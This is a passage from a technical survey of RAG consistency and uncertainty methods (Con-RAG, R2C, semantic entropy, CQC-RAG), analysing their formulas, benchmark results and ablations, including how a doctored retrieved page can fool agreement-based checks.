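ROUGE rose from 21.9 to 24.2 on ELI5 but fell from 26.9 to 23.5 on Natural Questions. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) offers a more direct remedy by adding a separate reward for informative answers.

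The gain in consistency comes from more than repeating the same words. When the researchers replaced BLEU with BERTScore, which compares learned vectors and so tolerates synonyms, end-to-end agreement in wording on Natural Questions fell from 22.8% to 18.5%, while agreement in content stayed about the same (59.3% and 60.1%).

### When the retriever returns different documents

Con-RAG trains only the generator, so its retriever is still as sensitive to wording. To see how far the generator can compensate, Hamman and colleagues divided the Natural Questions set by how much the documents retrieved for different paraphrases overlapped. The gap is the difference between generator consistency and end-to-end consistency, in percentage points of content.

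| Jaccard overlap | Share of questions | Method | Generator | End-to-end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 31% | Ordinary RAG | 67.0 | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| | | Con-RAG | 74.8 | 55.2 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45% | Ordinary RAG | 68.4 | 54.0 | 14.4 |
| | | Con-RAG | 75.6 | 59.8 | 15.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 24% | Ordinary RAG | 69.2 | 64.9 | 4.3 |
| | | Con-RAG | 76.1 | 67.5 | 8.6 |

Training helped most where the documents overlapped least, adding 13.7 points to end-to-end consistency. Even so, Con-RAG with low overlap (55.2%) was less consistent than the untrained system with high overlap (64.9%). In the other two groups, training widened the gap between consistency with fixed documents and consistency with changing ones. Over the whole dataset, that gap grew from 15.0 to 16.2 points. A trained generator can therefore make up for part of the retriever's inconsistency, but a retriever that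 returned similar documents for every wording would still improve consistency considerably.

Retrieving 15 passages instead of five lowered Con-RAG's end-to-end consistency from 59.3% to 56.1%, while accuracy rose by 2 points. The researchers propose training the retriever and generator together, with a reward for returning similar documents. This would add more training to a method that already needs access to the generator's weights and used eight high-end graphics cards to retrain all of them. *CQC-RAG* (2026) instead uses the paraphrases when the system answers, without training.

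A generator could also become consistent by relying less on its documents. If the passages change with every wording, the model's own memory is the most stable source of answers. A model that has memorized Peter Lind as the museum's director could earn a high similarity reward by answering "Lind" to all six paraphrases, whether or not the passages included the museum's website. The F1 term would discourage this where the correct answer is known, but for long answers only the documents could show that the director had changed. The Con-RAG tests compare paraphrases of questions whose answers stay fixed. Replacing the supporting documents with updated ones, and checking whether all the answers change together, would show whether the generator still uses its documents.

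## Sampling varied answers to detect an unreliable one: R2C

Con-RAG trains a generator to give the same answer every time. Other methods leave the generator unchanged and run it several times on the same question, with some randomness in the output. If the results differ, they treat the answer as likely to be unreliable.

### Measuring disagreement

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2023. The model reasons through a question several times, and the most common final answer is chosen. This assumes that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer more often than faulty reasoning does. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) tested formal versions of this assumption on eight datasets of question answering, summarisation and database queries, and found support for it. The share of samples that agree can therefore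 serve as a confidence score.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread. It groups answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, give the formula as

SE = −Σ P_m · log P_m

where P_m is the share of the probability that falls on group m. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group.

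Suppose a system answers the question about the Aldmere Museum's director ten times, with six answers for Amado, three for Lind and one for Voss. The majority vote picks Amado with a confidence of 0.6. The entropy, using the simpler version, is

−(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.3 · ln 0.3 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten identical answers would have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would have an entropy of 2.30. If the four answers that don't name Amado all named different people, the majority share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

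### When every sample reads the same document

Both measures fail if the samples share a mistake. If the retriever returns only a doctored page that names Clara Voss, the generator will probably answer "Voss" in all ten samples. The confidence is then 1 and the entropy 0, even though the answer is wrong.

Even an irrelevant document can make answers look more certain. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 questions from PopQA. Their version of semantic entropy uses a larger scale than the one above. For Llama 2 7B, entropy averaged 4.86 without documents, 4.37 with a deliberately irrelevant document and 3.19 with a relevant one. Even when passages from BM25 turned a right answer into a wrong one, entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55. The two models in the study are old and small, so newer ones may behave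 differently.

Their remedy adjusts the score according to whether the documents support the answer. It helped in their tests, but they assume that the documents are true and don't contradict one another. The doctored page fully supports "Voss", so the adjustment would make this false answer look even safer.

Taking more samples doesn't help much either. Xie and Sun (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting*, show how shared errors weaken a vote. If each of N voters is wrong with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the number of wrong votes has the variance

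N · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

By this measure, N samples with correlation ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ) independent samples. With a correlation of 0.5, ten samples count as about 1.8 independent ones.

In Xie and Sun's own system, VOTE-RAG, three copies of Llama-3.1-8B each write a query, read all the retrieved documents and vote on the answer. Exact match was 37.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 38.2% for ordinary RAG, and 28.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 14.8%. The gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA may come more from the extra queries than from the vote, because its questions need facts from several documents.

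### Disturbing the search on purpose

Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, propose a method that makes the samples read different documents. They call it Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency, or R2C. It applies to systems that search in several steps, where each step consists of a thought and a search query, and the last step consists of a thought and an answer. R2C works as follows:

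1. The system answers the question normally. This gives the main answer r.
2. For each further sample, R2C picks one of three actions at random:
   - Query paraphrasing keeps the thought at a randomly chosen search step but rewords the query.
   - Critical rethinking also starts from a random search step. The model writes a thought that rejects the retrieved information as unhelpful, irrelevant or misleading, then writes a new query.
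   - Answer validation starts from the end of the run. The model summarises all the documents, then checks whether they support the answer and whether the answer fully addresses the question.
3. The system continues normally from the changed step until it reaches an answer.
4. After B samples, the confidence score is the share of sampled answers that mean the same as the main one:

   C = (1/B) · Σ 1[r_b ≡ r]

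A language model decides whether two answers are equivalent. The score measures support for the main answer, which may not be the most common one. In the split of 6, 3 and 1, the confidence would be 0.3 if the main answer were Lind.

A small change to one query can affect every later step, as in the adaptive systems that Jang and colleagues tested. Critical rethinking goes further by prompting the model to reject the evidence even if it is good. A well-supported answer should stay the same because the new search finds the same fact elsewhere.

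### Two questions through R2C

One worked example asks for the current name of the home ground of the football club that lost the 2003 South Australian grand final to the Central District Bulldogs. In its main run, Search-R1 looked up the final, concluded that the losing club was Port Adelaide Magpies, searched for the club's home base and wrongly answered "Thebarton Oval".

R2C then took ten samples. In one, it reworded the second query as "primary location of Port Adelaide Magpies", and the system answered "Football Park". In another, the critical rethinking step rejected the search for a home base as too simple and replaced it with a search for the club's training and administrative facilities, which led to "AAMI Stadium". Answer validation found that the documents covered finals from the 1990s and didn't mention 2003. After more searches, one of these runs ended with "Adelaide Oval".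 Only one of the ten samples repeated "Thebarton Oval", so the confidence was 0.1.

The low score was a correct warning, but it didn't show where the problem was. Many of the samples disagreed about the ground while still assuming that the club was Port Adelaide. Changing the second step leaves any mistake in the first step uncorrected. The validation step's comment about the missing final was more informative than the score.

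The other example is a question about who directed the 1987 thriller featuring the actor who played Bob Charles in *Not Necessarily the News*. The main answer, Adrian Lyne, was right, but only four of the ten samples gave the same answer, and others gave Curtis Hanson. Soudani and colleagues count this as a failure of the score. However, the main run reached the right director even though it had identified the wrong actor, Bryan Murray, while some of the samples correctly identified Stuart Pankin. A confidence of 0.4 is too low for a correct answer, but it is arguably fair given the faulty reasoning.

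### How well agreement separates right from wrong

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.1. The right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 75%. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank, so a high AUROC doesn't mean answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

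The main test used 500 questions from each of PopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with passages from Wikipedia. Soudani and colleagues ran five multi-step systems (Self-Ask, ReAct, Search-o1, ReSearch and Search-R1) based on Qwen-2.5-7B and took ten samples per question. The table compares R2C with three other methods that measure agreement between complete runs. RrrC and ReaC are earlier methods that restart the main run partway through.

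| Method | What can change between samples | Distinct documents per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RrrC | Only the reasoning after the last search | 5.8 | 70.6 |
| Self-consistency | The whole run | 15.4 | 74.3 |
| ReaC | Everything after a random step | 16.4 | 76.5 |
| R2C | One deliberate change and everything after it | 24.7 | 82.0 |

RrrC reuses the main run's documents and scores lowest, as expected if agreement between answers based on the same documents is weak evidence. ReaC is the closest comparison for R2C because it also restarts from a point in the main run, but it relies on chance for a different continuation. R2C's deliberate changes therefore seem to account for most of the 5.5-point difference between them.

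R2C had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and dataset. It averaged 83.5% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 74.2% for ReaC, and 80.9% with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 77.2%. ReSearch and Search-R1, which exist only as trained versions of Qwen, were not part of these two tests.

Semantic entropy reached 57.5% in the main test, while counting the different meanings among the samples reached 67.9%. The probabilities that semantic entropy uses as weights seem to have lowered its score. Another method, P(true), shows the model its sampled answers and uses the probability that the model then calls the main answer true. It reached 76.7%, about the same as ReaC.

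Mixing the three actions isn't always best. Answer validation alone worked better for Self-Ask, and paraphrasing alone worked slightly better in a test on HotpotQA.

With only three samples, R2C reached an AUROC of about 77%, which self-consistency and ReaC needed ten samples to match. It generated about 700 tokens, compared with 1,700 for the other methods. On PopQA, whose questions need only one fact, R2C had no advantage for three of the five systems when all methods generated the same number of tokens. The 82% result still takes ten extra runs, each of which may involve several searches. Running them in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation.

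None of these tests added false documents. Different queries might not help if they all lead to the same false page. In DRNoise, GPT-5.4 found the false page on every question.

### Withholding answers

To decide when a system should abstain, an operator sets a threshold for its confidence score. Soudani and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.95 on separate questions, and 0.9 worked best for all the methods. At that threshold, R2C with ten samples gives an answer only if at least nine of them agree with it. It would withhold both answers in the worked examples, including the correct one about Adrian Lyne.

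The decision to answer or abstain is scored by abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. R2C averaged 80.3%, compared with 75.4% for ReaC. These figures look less impressive given that a system that never answers would score about 72%, because the five systems answered only about 28% of the questions correctly by exact match. The table gives abstention accuracy in percent, with the column for a system that never answers calculated from the published exact-match scores.

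| Dataset | Never answers | ReaC | R2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 62.8 | 72.8 | 78.6 |
| HotpotQA | 66.0 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| MuSiQue | 87.2 | 83.7 | 87.4 |

R2C was useful on PopQA and HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, it made about as many correct decisions as a system that never answers, though it did give some right answers. A system that never answers would also score well on abstention F1, which combines the precision and recall of the decision to abstain. It would have scored about 83, while R2C averaged 85.8 and ReaC 80.8.

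### Choosing between systems

The same score can help choose between several systems' answers. R2C Select groups equivalent answers and adds up the confidence in each group. If three systems answer Amado with confidences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and one answers Lind with 0.9, Amado wins with a total of 1.2.

When choosing among the five systems' answers, this method reached an average exact match of 39.9%, compared with 33.0% for the best single system, Search-R1. Choosing a right answer whenever any system had one would have scored 47.4%. Picking the single answer with the highest confidence, without grouping, scored 36.2%, so more than half of the gain over Search-R1 came from adding up the support of several systems. The method needs a lot of computation, with 55 runs per question for five systems at ten samples each. CQC-RAG instead chooses between answers by their stability across paraphrases.

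### Judging the passages instead

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata avoid sampling altogether. They train a small model to predict whether a passage will help a particular generator answer a question:

1. For each training question, the generator answers five times, each time with a different one of the top five passages.
2. An LLM judge marks each answer right (a = 1) or wrong (a = 0). Another model estimates how far the passage supports the answer, with e between 0 and 1. The passage's usefulness is

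   v = (a + e) / 2

3. The small model learns to score the more useful passage in each pair higher by a set margin. An additional term in the training loss teaches it to predict whether the answer is right.
4. For a new question, the small model scores each retrieved passage, and the highest score becomes the confidence in the answer.

One question asks who sings "Does He Love You" with the country singer Reba McEntire. Gemma 2 9B answered correctly when given a passage that names Linda Davis, but it named other artists when given passages about an album of duets. The small model gave the album passages low scores, but the passage naming Davis was enough to make the overall confidence high.

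The next table shows AUROC, averaged over six datasets with short answers.

| Generator | Semantic entropy | P(true) | Predicted usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 70% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 78% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 73% | 79% |

The advantage was largest on RefuNQ, which includes questions about things that don't exist. Predicted usefulness scored 80% to 82% there, compared with 58% to 61% for semantic entropy. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest that the generators confidently make up answers to such questions. Repeated sampling may then produce little disagreement, but a model that takes the passages as input can detect that none of them helps.

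Predicting usefulness also takes much less computation than semantic entropy. It needs five calls to the small model, while semantic entropy with ten samples needs 11 calls to the generator and up to 45 comparisons between answers. But the small model needs training for each generator, and it worked less well on unfamiliar data. After training on SQuAD, it did only slightly better on Natural Questions and WebQuestions than a simple measure based on the probability of the generated words. These tests used a single search per question, so the scores are not comparable with R2C's.

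Using the highest score also hides contradictions. If the museum's website and the doctored copy are both in the context, either page can make the confidence high. To lower its score for the doctored page, the small model would have to detect from the text that the page is misleading.

### Different causes of the same disagreement

A low agreement score doesn't explain why the answers differ. At least three situations could produce the split of 6, 3 and 1 in answers about the museum's director:

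- The documents contradict each other, for example because some are out of date.
- Several towns have an Aldmere Museum, and the samples answer about different ones.
- No document names the director, and the generator guesses.

Abstention is appropriate only in the last of the three cases, but a threshold of 0.9 leads to it in all of them. Soudani and colleagues state that R2C measures only total uncertainty and doesn't try to separate uncertainty in the model from uncertainty in the data.

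In *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in RAG systems, one method became both less accurate and less certain on a set of olympiad problems as it retrieved more passages. The paper suggests that irrelevant passages caused "confusion or conflicting information", but the drop in certainty can't distinguish between the two.

Comparing samples drawn with fixed documents to samples drawn with changing documents, as in the paraphrase tests, would help show whether retrieval is the problem. R2C already records which action came before each answer, and in the question about the film director, answer validation supported the main answer while paraphrasing did not. Averaging all the samples into one number discards this information. Telling whether the documents contradict each other or the question is ambiguous would still require reading the documents. EvidentialRAG computes its uncertainty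 from them, but it treats both cases as conflict.

Contradictory documents may also produce no disagreement among the sampled answers. A generator that always follows the first document, or the answer repeated most often, will give the same name in every sample. Training like Con-RAG's could have a similar effect.

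## Choosing the answer that holds across paraphrases: CQC-RAG

R2C changes a search partway through to find out how far to trust one main answer. CQC-RAG (short for cross-query consistency), a June 2026 method that needs no training, instead uses paraphrases of the question to produce several answers and then picks one. It is based on the hypothesis that a correct answer keeps a high confidence score under every wording of the question, while the score of an error caused by noise documents varies with the wording.

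In the museum example, the old travel guide moved to the top of the results only when the question contained "runs". An answer taken from the guide may look more convincing under that wording than under the others. Con-RAG trains a generator to remove such variation, whereas CQC-RAG uses it to choose between answers.

### From one question to 25 scores

The method works as follows:

1. The system runs one search and keeps the results as a shared pool of documents.
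2. Qwen3-8B writes four paraphrases of the question. The prompt forbids any change to names, dates, titles or quoted text. It asks for synonyms, a different word order, and a mix of questions and commands.
3. A reranker orders the pool separately for each of the five wordings. The top five passages become the context, or the top ten if the questions need several facts.
4. For each wording, Qwen3-8B first copies the text in the context that answers the question, then gives an answer based only on that text. This produces five pairs, each with an answer α and its evidence E.
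5. A different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, checks each pair against all five wordings. For a wording q, the system takes the model's logits for "Yes" and "No" and computes

   P(valid | α, E, q) = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

6. The system combines the five results for each pair into a score S and returns the answer with the highest one.

Because all the wordings share one pool of documents, any improvement must come from how the system uses the documents, not from finding more of them. Reranking can still change the answers. In the Stable-RAG experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that reordering the same five passages was enough to change them.

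Because the paraphrases share one pool of documents, none of them can bring in the right document if the first search misses it. Keeping names unchanged across the paraphrases is sensible when the names are right, but if a user types "Aldmare Museum" by mistake, all five wordings repeat the misspelling.

### How much the variance counts

The score is the mean μ of the five results minus a penalty for their variance σ²:

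S = μ − λ · σ², with λ = 0.5 · μ

Two invented answers show how the penalty can change the choice.

| Five results | Mean | Variance | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 five times | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 four times, 0.05 once | 0.81 | 0.144 | 0.75 |

The second answer has the higher mean, but the first one wins because it is steadier.

This can happen only when the means are close. For results between 0 and 1, the variance is at most μ(1 − μ), so the penalty is at most 0.5 · μ² · (1 − μ), which peaks at 0.074 when μ = 2/3. An answer whose mean is more than 0.074 above all the others therefore always wins, however unstable it is. If the steady answer in the table had scored 0.7 five times, it would have lost to the unstable one. The mean will usually decide which answer wins, and none of the reported ablations sets λ to 0 to show what the penalty adds.

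The formula also does not account for how many of the five runs gave the same answer. If four runs return Ruth Amado with scores of 0.85 and one returns Peter Lind with a score of 0.9, the system chooses Lind, whereas self-consistency would choose Amado. In CQC-RAG, "consistency" refers to the evaluator's approval of an answer rather than agreement among the runs.

The variance measures something narrower than the hypothesis suggests. The developers derive their score from an average over wordings in which each wording has its own context C_i:

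P(α | intent) ≈ average of P(α | C_i, q_i)

When the actual score is computed, the evaluator receives the same quoted evidence E every time, and only the question changes. The variance therefore reflects how sensitive Mistral is to the question's wording, not whether the other contexts support the answer.

The developers argue that a factual statement should count as support under any equivalent wording. But an evaluator that understood every paraphrase perfectly would give five equal results for each pair, whether the statement was true or false, so the variance would always be 0. The penalty works only to the extent that the evaluator is sensitive to wording. Averaging the five results could still help by smoothing out random errors in the evaluator's judgement, even if the hypothesis were wrong.

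### Four other ways to use several queries or answers

The tests compare CQC-RAG with four methods that also work with more than one query or answer.

*DMQR-RAG* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the question in four ways to find more documents. One rewrite cleans up the question, a second reduces it to keywords, a third adds a made-up answer, and a fourth keeps only the core of the question. Only the first comes close to a paraphrase. The system retrieves ten documents for each rewrite and ten for the original, a reranker picks five of the 50, and the generator answers once. With GPT-4, this raised accuracy on FreshQA from 69.0% for the original question alone to 76.7%.

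SPARC-RAG (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) searches in rounds. In each round, a language model writes several complementary queries, and each query starts a branch with its own evidence and answer. The system picks the best branch, merges the evidence, and decides whether to stop or start another round. Training raised the MuSiQue F1 of Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of the two models used, from 24.3 to 32.4. The comparison with CQC-RAG uses the untrained version of SPARC-RAG.

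The closest forerunner of CQC-RAG's score comes from *Speculative RAG* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). This method sorts the retrieved documents into clusters and builds small subsets with one document from each cluster. A small model drafts an answer with a rationale from each subset. A second model then scores every draft, partly by its probability of replying "Yes" when asked whether the rationale supports the answer. CQC-RAG asks a similar question under five wordings instead of one. In Speculative RAG, picking a draft at random instead of by score lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 74.2% to 68.6%.

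Wang and colleagues also trained their drafting model for the task. On MuSiQue, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.0%, the trained drafter alone scored 27.9%, and the drafter with a verifier of the same size scored 31.0%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training. The version of their method in the CQC-RAG comparison probably lacks this training, because all the methods there use the same backbone model.

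Self-Certainty, the fourth baseline, samples several answers from one context and measures how sharply the generator's probabilities single out each next token. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it for an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens as

−(1 / (n · V)) · Σ Σ log(V · p(j | x, y_<i))

where p(j | x, y_<i) is the probability of token j at position i, given the prompt x and the answer so far. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and 0.97 with three of 0.01 scores 2.08.

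Kang and colleagues found that picking the most certain sample did worse than majority voting on mathematics problems with clear answers, because some wrong samples get very high certainty scores. They therefore rank the N samples from most to least certain and give the sample at rank r a weight of (N − r + 1)^p. With five samples and p = 1, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the answer is Lind in the first and last samples and Amado in the other three, Amado wins 9 to 6. The CQC-RAG comparison uses the simpler version, picking the most certain answer, and would return Lind.

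### Results on four datasets

The developers tested CQC-RAG on TriviaQA, PopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. The PopQA questions concern obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. For HotpotQA and MuSiQue, they drew 1,000 questions each and searched only the passages that the datasets supply for those questions, so the collection always contained the supporting passages along with distracting ones. None of the four tests adds false documents.

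The table gives exact match in percent. All the methods use Qwen3-8B to answer, and the figures for CQC-RAG are averages over five runs.

| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.2 | 40.7 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Self-Certainty | 51.1 | 42.0 | 9.4 | 52.2 |
| Speculative RAG | 54.4 | 37.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| DMQR-RAG | 54.9 | 46.5 | 23.5 | 54.7 |
| SPARC-RAG | 36.7 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 42.2 |
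| CQC-RAG | 59.7 | 46.9 | 32.6 | 52.5 |

CQC-RAG had the highest exact match on three datasets and came second to DMQR-RAG on HotpotQA. Its lead over DMQR-RAG on PopQA is about six questions out of 1,399, and DMQR-RAG had a higher F1 there (53.3 against 53.2), so the two methods effectively tied on that dataset.

The developers attribute the HotpotQA result to document titles. Many of its questions depend on finding a page with a particular title, and paraphrases that keep every name barely change which titles match. DMQR-RAG's rewrites can add new terms that match a title. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

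Some baseline scores suggest that the methods used different prompts or output formats. Self-Certainty answers from the same context as ordinary RAG and differs only in choosing among sampled answers, yet it scored 52.2% on HotpotQA, while ordinary RAG scored 12.6%. Better selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points, so CQC-RAG's similar lead over ordinary RAG on that dataset is weak evidence for its method.

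SPARC-RAG's developers attribute its low scores on TriviaQA and PopQA to long answers, which exact match counts as wrong. But when Yang and colleagues tested the untrained version with Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, it had an exact match of 35.6%, compared with 2.4% for ordinary RAG, so the method does not always produce long answers.

### Where the improvement comes from

The developers removed one part of CQC-RAG at a time. The table shows exact match, with the loss in brackets.

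| Version | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.39 | 32.90 |
| Five samples from one context instead of paraphrases | 59.87 (−0.52) | 32.50 (−0.40) |
| Paraphrases, but one shared document order | 59.15 (−1.24) | 32.50 (−0.40) |
| Each answer scored only under its own wording | 59.57 (−0.82) | 31.40 (−1.50) |
| Qwen3-8B scores its own answers | 57.83 (−2.56) | 32.60 (−0.30) |
| No evidence extraction before answering | 44.47 (−15.92) | 24.30 (−8.60) |

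The version without paraphrases draws four answers at random from the original question's context, apparently in addition to the ordinary one. It lost only about half a point on each dataset. Extracting the evidence first mattered far more than anything else. Without it, CQC-RAG scored lower on TriviaQA than ordinary RAG, even with the paraphrases, reranking and evaluator.

Part of that effect may come from answer format. The prompt that asks for evidence also asks for a "concise answer", and both exact match and F1 penalise extra words. F1 fell by 12.7 points on TriviaQA and 6.2 on MuSiQue. Relaxed match, the looser measure used in the Con-RAG tests, would show how many answers actually became wrong.

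The smaller losses on TriviaQA are within the variation between runs. The full method averaged 59.65% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35, but the single run used for the ablations scored 60.39%. The version without paraphrases scored 59.87%, which is above the five-run average. For what appears to be the same setup, in which Qwen3-8B evaluates its own answers, the paper reports 57.83% in one table and 58.24% in another.

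The best evidence for scoring under several wordings is the 1.5-point loss on MuSiQue when cross-query scoring is removed, or 15 questions out of 1,000. Even this result is hard to reconcile with the first ablation, which removed the paraphrases. Without paraphrases, the system presumably has only one wording to score with, so it should also lose the benefit of cross-query scoring. Yet it lost less than the version that dropped only cross-query scoring.

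### Two single-wording scores that disagree

In a second test, the developers kept CQC-RAG's candidate answers fixed and changed only the rule for choosing among them.

| Rule | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.24 | 27.00 |
| Highest probability of the answer's tokens | 58.34 | 28.40 |
| Lowest perplexity | 58.14 | 27.80 |
| Probability of "Yes" under the answer's own wording | 58.96 | 26.80 |
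| Mistral picks from the list of answers | 57.93 | 27.10 |
| CQC-RAG | 60.39 | 32.90 |

CQC-RAG's rule beat majority voting by 2.15 points on TriviaQA and 5.90 on MuSiQue. This is a fairer test than the comparison with other systems because every rule selected from the same answers. Much of the improvement over ordinary RAG comes before selection, since majority voting over these answers already scored 9 points more than ordinary RAG on TriviaQA and almost 15 more on MuSiQue.

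The developers describe the "Yes" rule as a single-query version of their score. That description also fits the ablation in which the evaluator checks each answer only under its own wording. However, the "Yes" rule scored 26.80% on MuSiQue, while the ablation scored 31.40%.

The paper doesn't explain the 4.6-point difference, which may come from details of the scoring. The "Yes" rule may give the evaluator all the retrieved passages instead of the quoted text. It may also use the plain probability of "Yes", whereas CQC-RAG divides that by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the evaluator gives one answer a probability of 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", and another answer 0.4 for each, with the rest going to other tokens. The second answer ranks higher by plain probability, 0.4 to 0.3, but the first ranks higher after the division, 0.75 to 0.5. A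 different evaluator is a less likely cause, since replacing Mistral with Qwen3-8B lowered the result on MuSiQue by only 0.3 points.

Paraphrases account for only about a quarter of the full method's gain over the "Yes" rule on MuSiQue. The full method scores 6.1 points higher, but 4.6 of those points appear when the evaluator still uses a single wording of the question, and adding the other wordings contributes only 1.5. The developers attribute the whole gain to cross-query consistency.

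### When an error passes under every wording

The hypothesis concerns errors that depend on how the question is worded, but a false document can be just as convincing under every wording. For example, the reranker will probably place the doctored copy of the museum's website that names Clara Voss near the top for all five wordings, and the generator can quote a clear sentence from it. The evaluator then receives the name Voss with a supporting sentence and might return 0.95 all five times, which would make the variance 0 and S 0.95.

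The real website has no advantage, because its sentence about Amado has the same form. The evaluator also never receives the two sentences together, so it can't detect that they conflict. Extracting evidence keeps the generator close to its documents, which helps when they are right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for SPARC-RAG, saying they don't expect it to guarantee a correct answer when the evidence is systematically misleading.

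CQC-RAG returns only one answer, even when a question is ambiguous. For Michael Jordan's birth year, for example, 1963 and 1956 could both score highly under every paraphrase. The method also has no rule for abstaining, so if all five candidates are wrong, it returns the one with the highest score. An operator could set a minimum for S, but would first have to check how well S separates right answers from wrong ones.

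A correct answer's score can also vary across paraphrases. If the evidence is spread over several passages, a short quotation may not contain all the reasoning, and small changes in the question may then change the evaluator's score. Faulty paraphrases have a similar effect. The developers measured the paraphrases of 500 questions per dataset and found that their cosine similarity to the originals averaged 0.93 on TriviaQA and 0.94 on MuSiQue. Two paraphrases of the same question differed in about half of their distinct words.

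High similarity doesn't guarantee the same meaning, as one of the paper's examples shows. A MuSiQue question mentions that the Warsaw Pact had its headquarters in a nation called "the nobilities commonwealth". It asks about a different country, the one the pact's top operatives came from. Three of the four paraphrases place "the headquarters of the nobilities commonwealth" in that second country. If the evaluator rejects a correct answer because a paraphrase no longer makes sense, the rejection still counts against the answer's score.

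### Calls and waiting time

CQC-RAG needs one search and six text-generation calls, one to write the paraphrases and five to answer. The five answering calls can run in parallel, so the user waits for only two calls in a row. The next table gives the developers' comparison.

| Method | Searches | Calls in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 1 | 1 |
| Self-Certainty | 1 | 1 |
| Speculative RAG | 1 | 2 |
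| DMQR-RAG | 1–5 | 2 |
| SPARC-RAG | 4–16 | 12–48 |
| CQC-RAG | 1 | 2 |

The CQC-RAG paper estimates the waiting time as T_rewrite + T_reason + ε, where ε covers reranking and evaluation, and calls ε negligible. This estimate is theoretical and assumes enough GPUs to run everything in parallel. For Speculative RAG, Wang and colleagues measured 1.93 seconds per question on TriviaQA, with five copies of the drafting model running at once.

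The estimate also seems to undercount the evaluation. The paper describes a batch of five checks and compares it with ten drafts in Speculative RAG, but scoring five pairs under five wordings takes 25 checks. Each check takes little compute, since the evaluator reads only a question, an answer and a short quotation, and produces no text. The generator uses more compute because it reads five contexts instead of one.

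More paraphrases bring little benefit for the extra computation. On TriviaQA, exact match was 60.3% with two paraphrases and 59.3% with ten. On MuSiQue, it rose from 33.0% with four to 33.5% with ten, a gain of five questions. Using ten paraphrases instead of four requires 11 answers rather than five, and 121 checks rather than 25.
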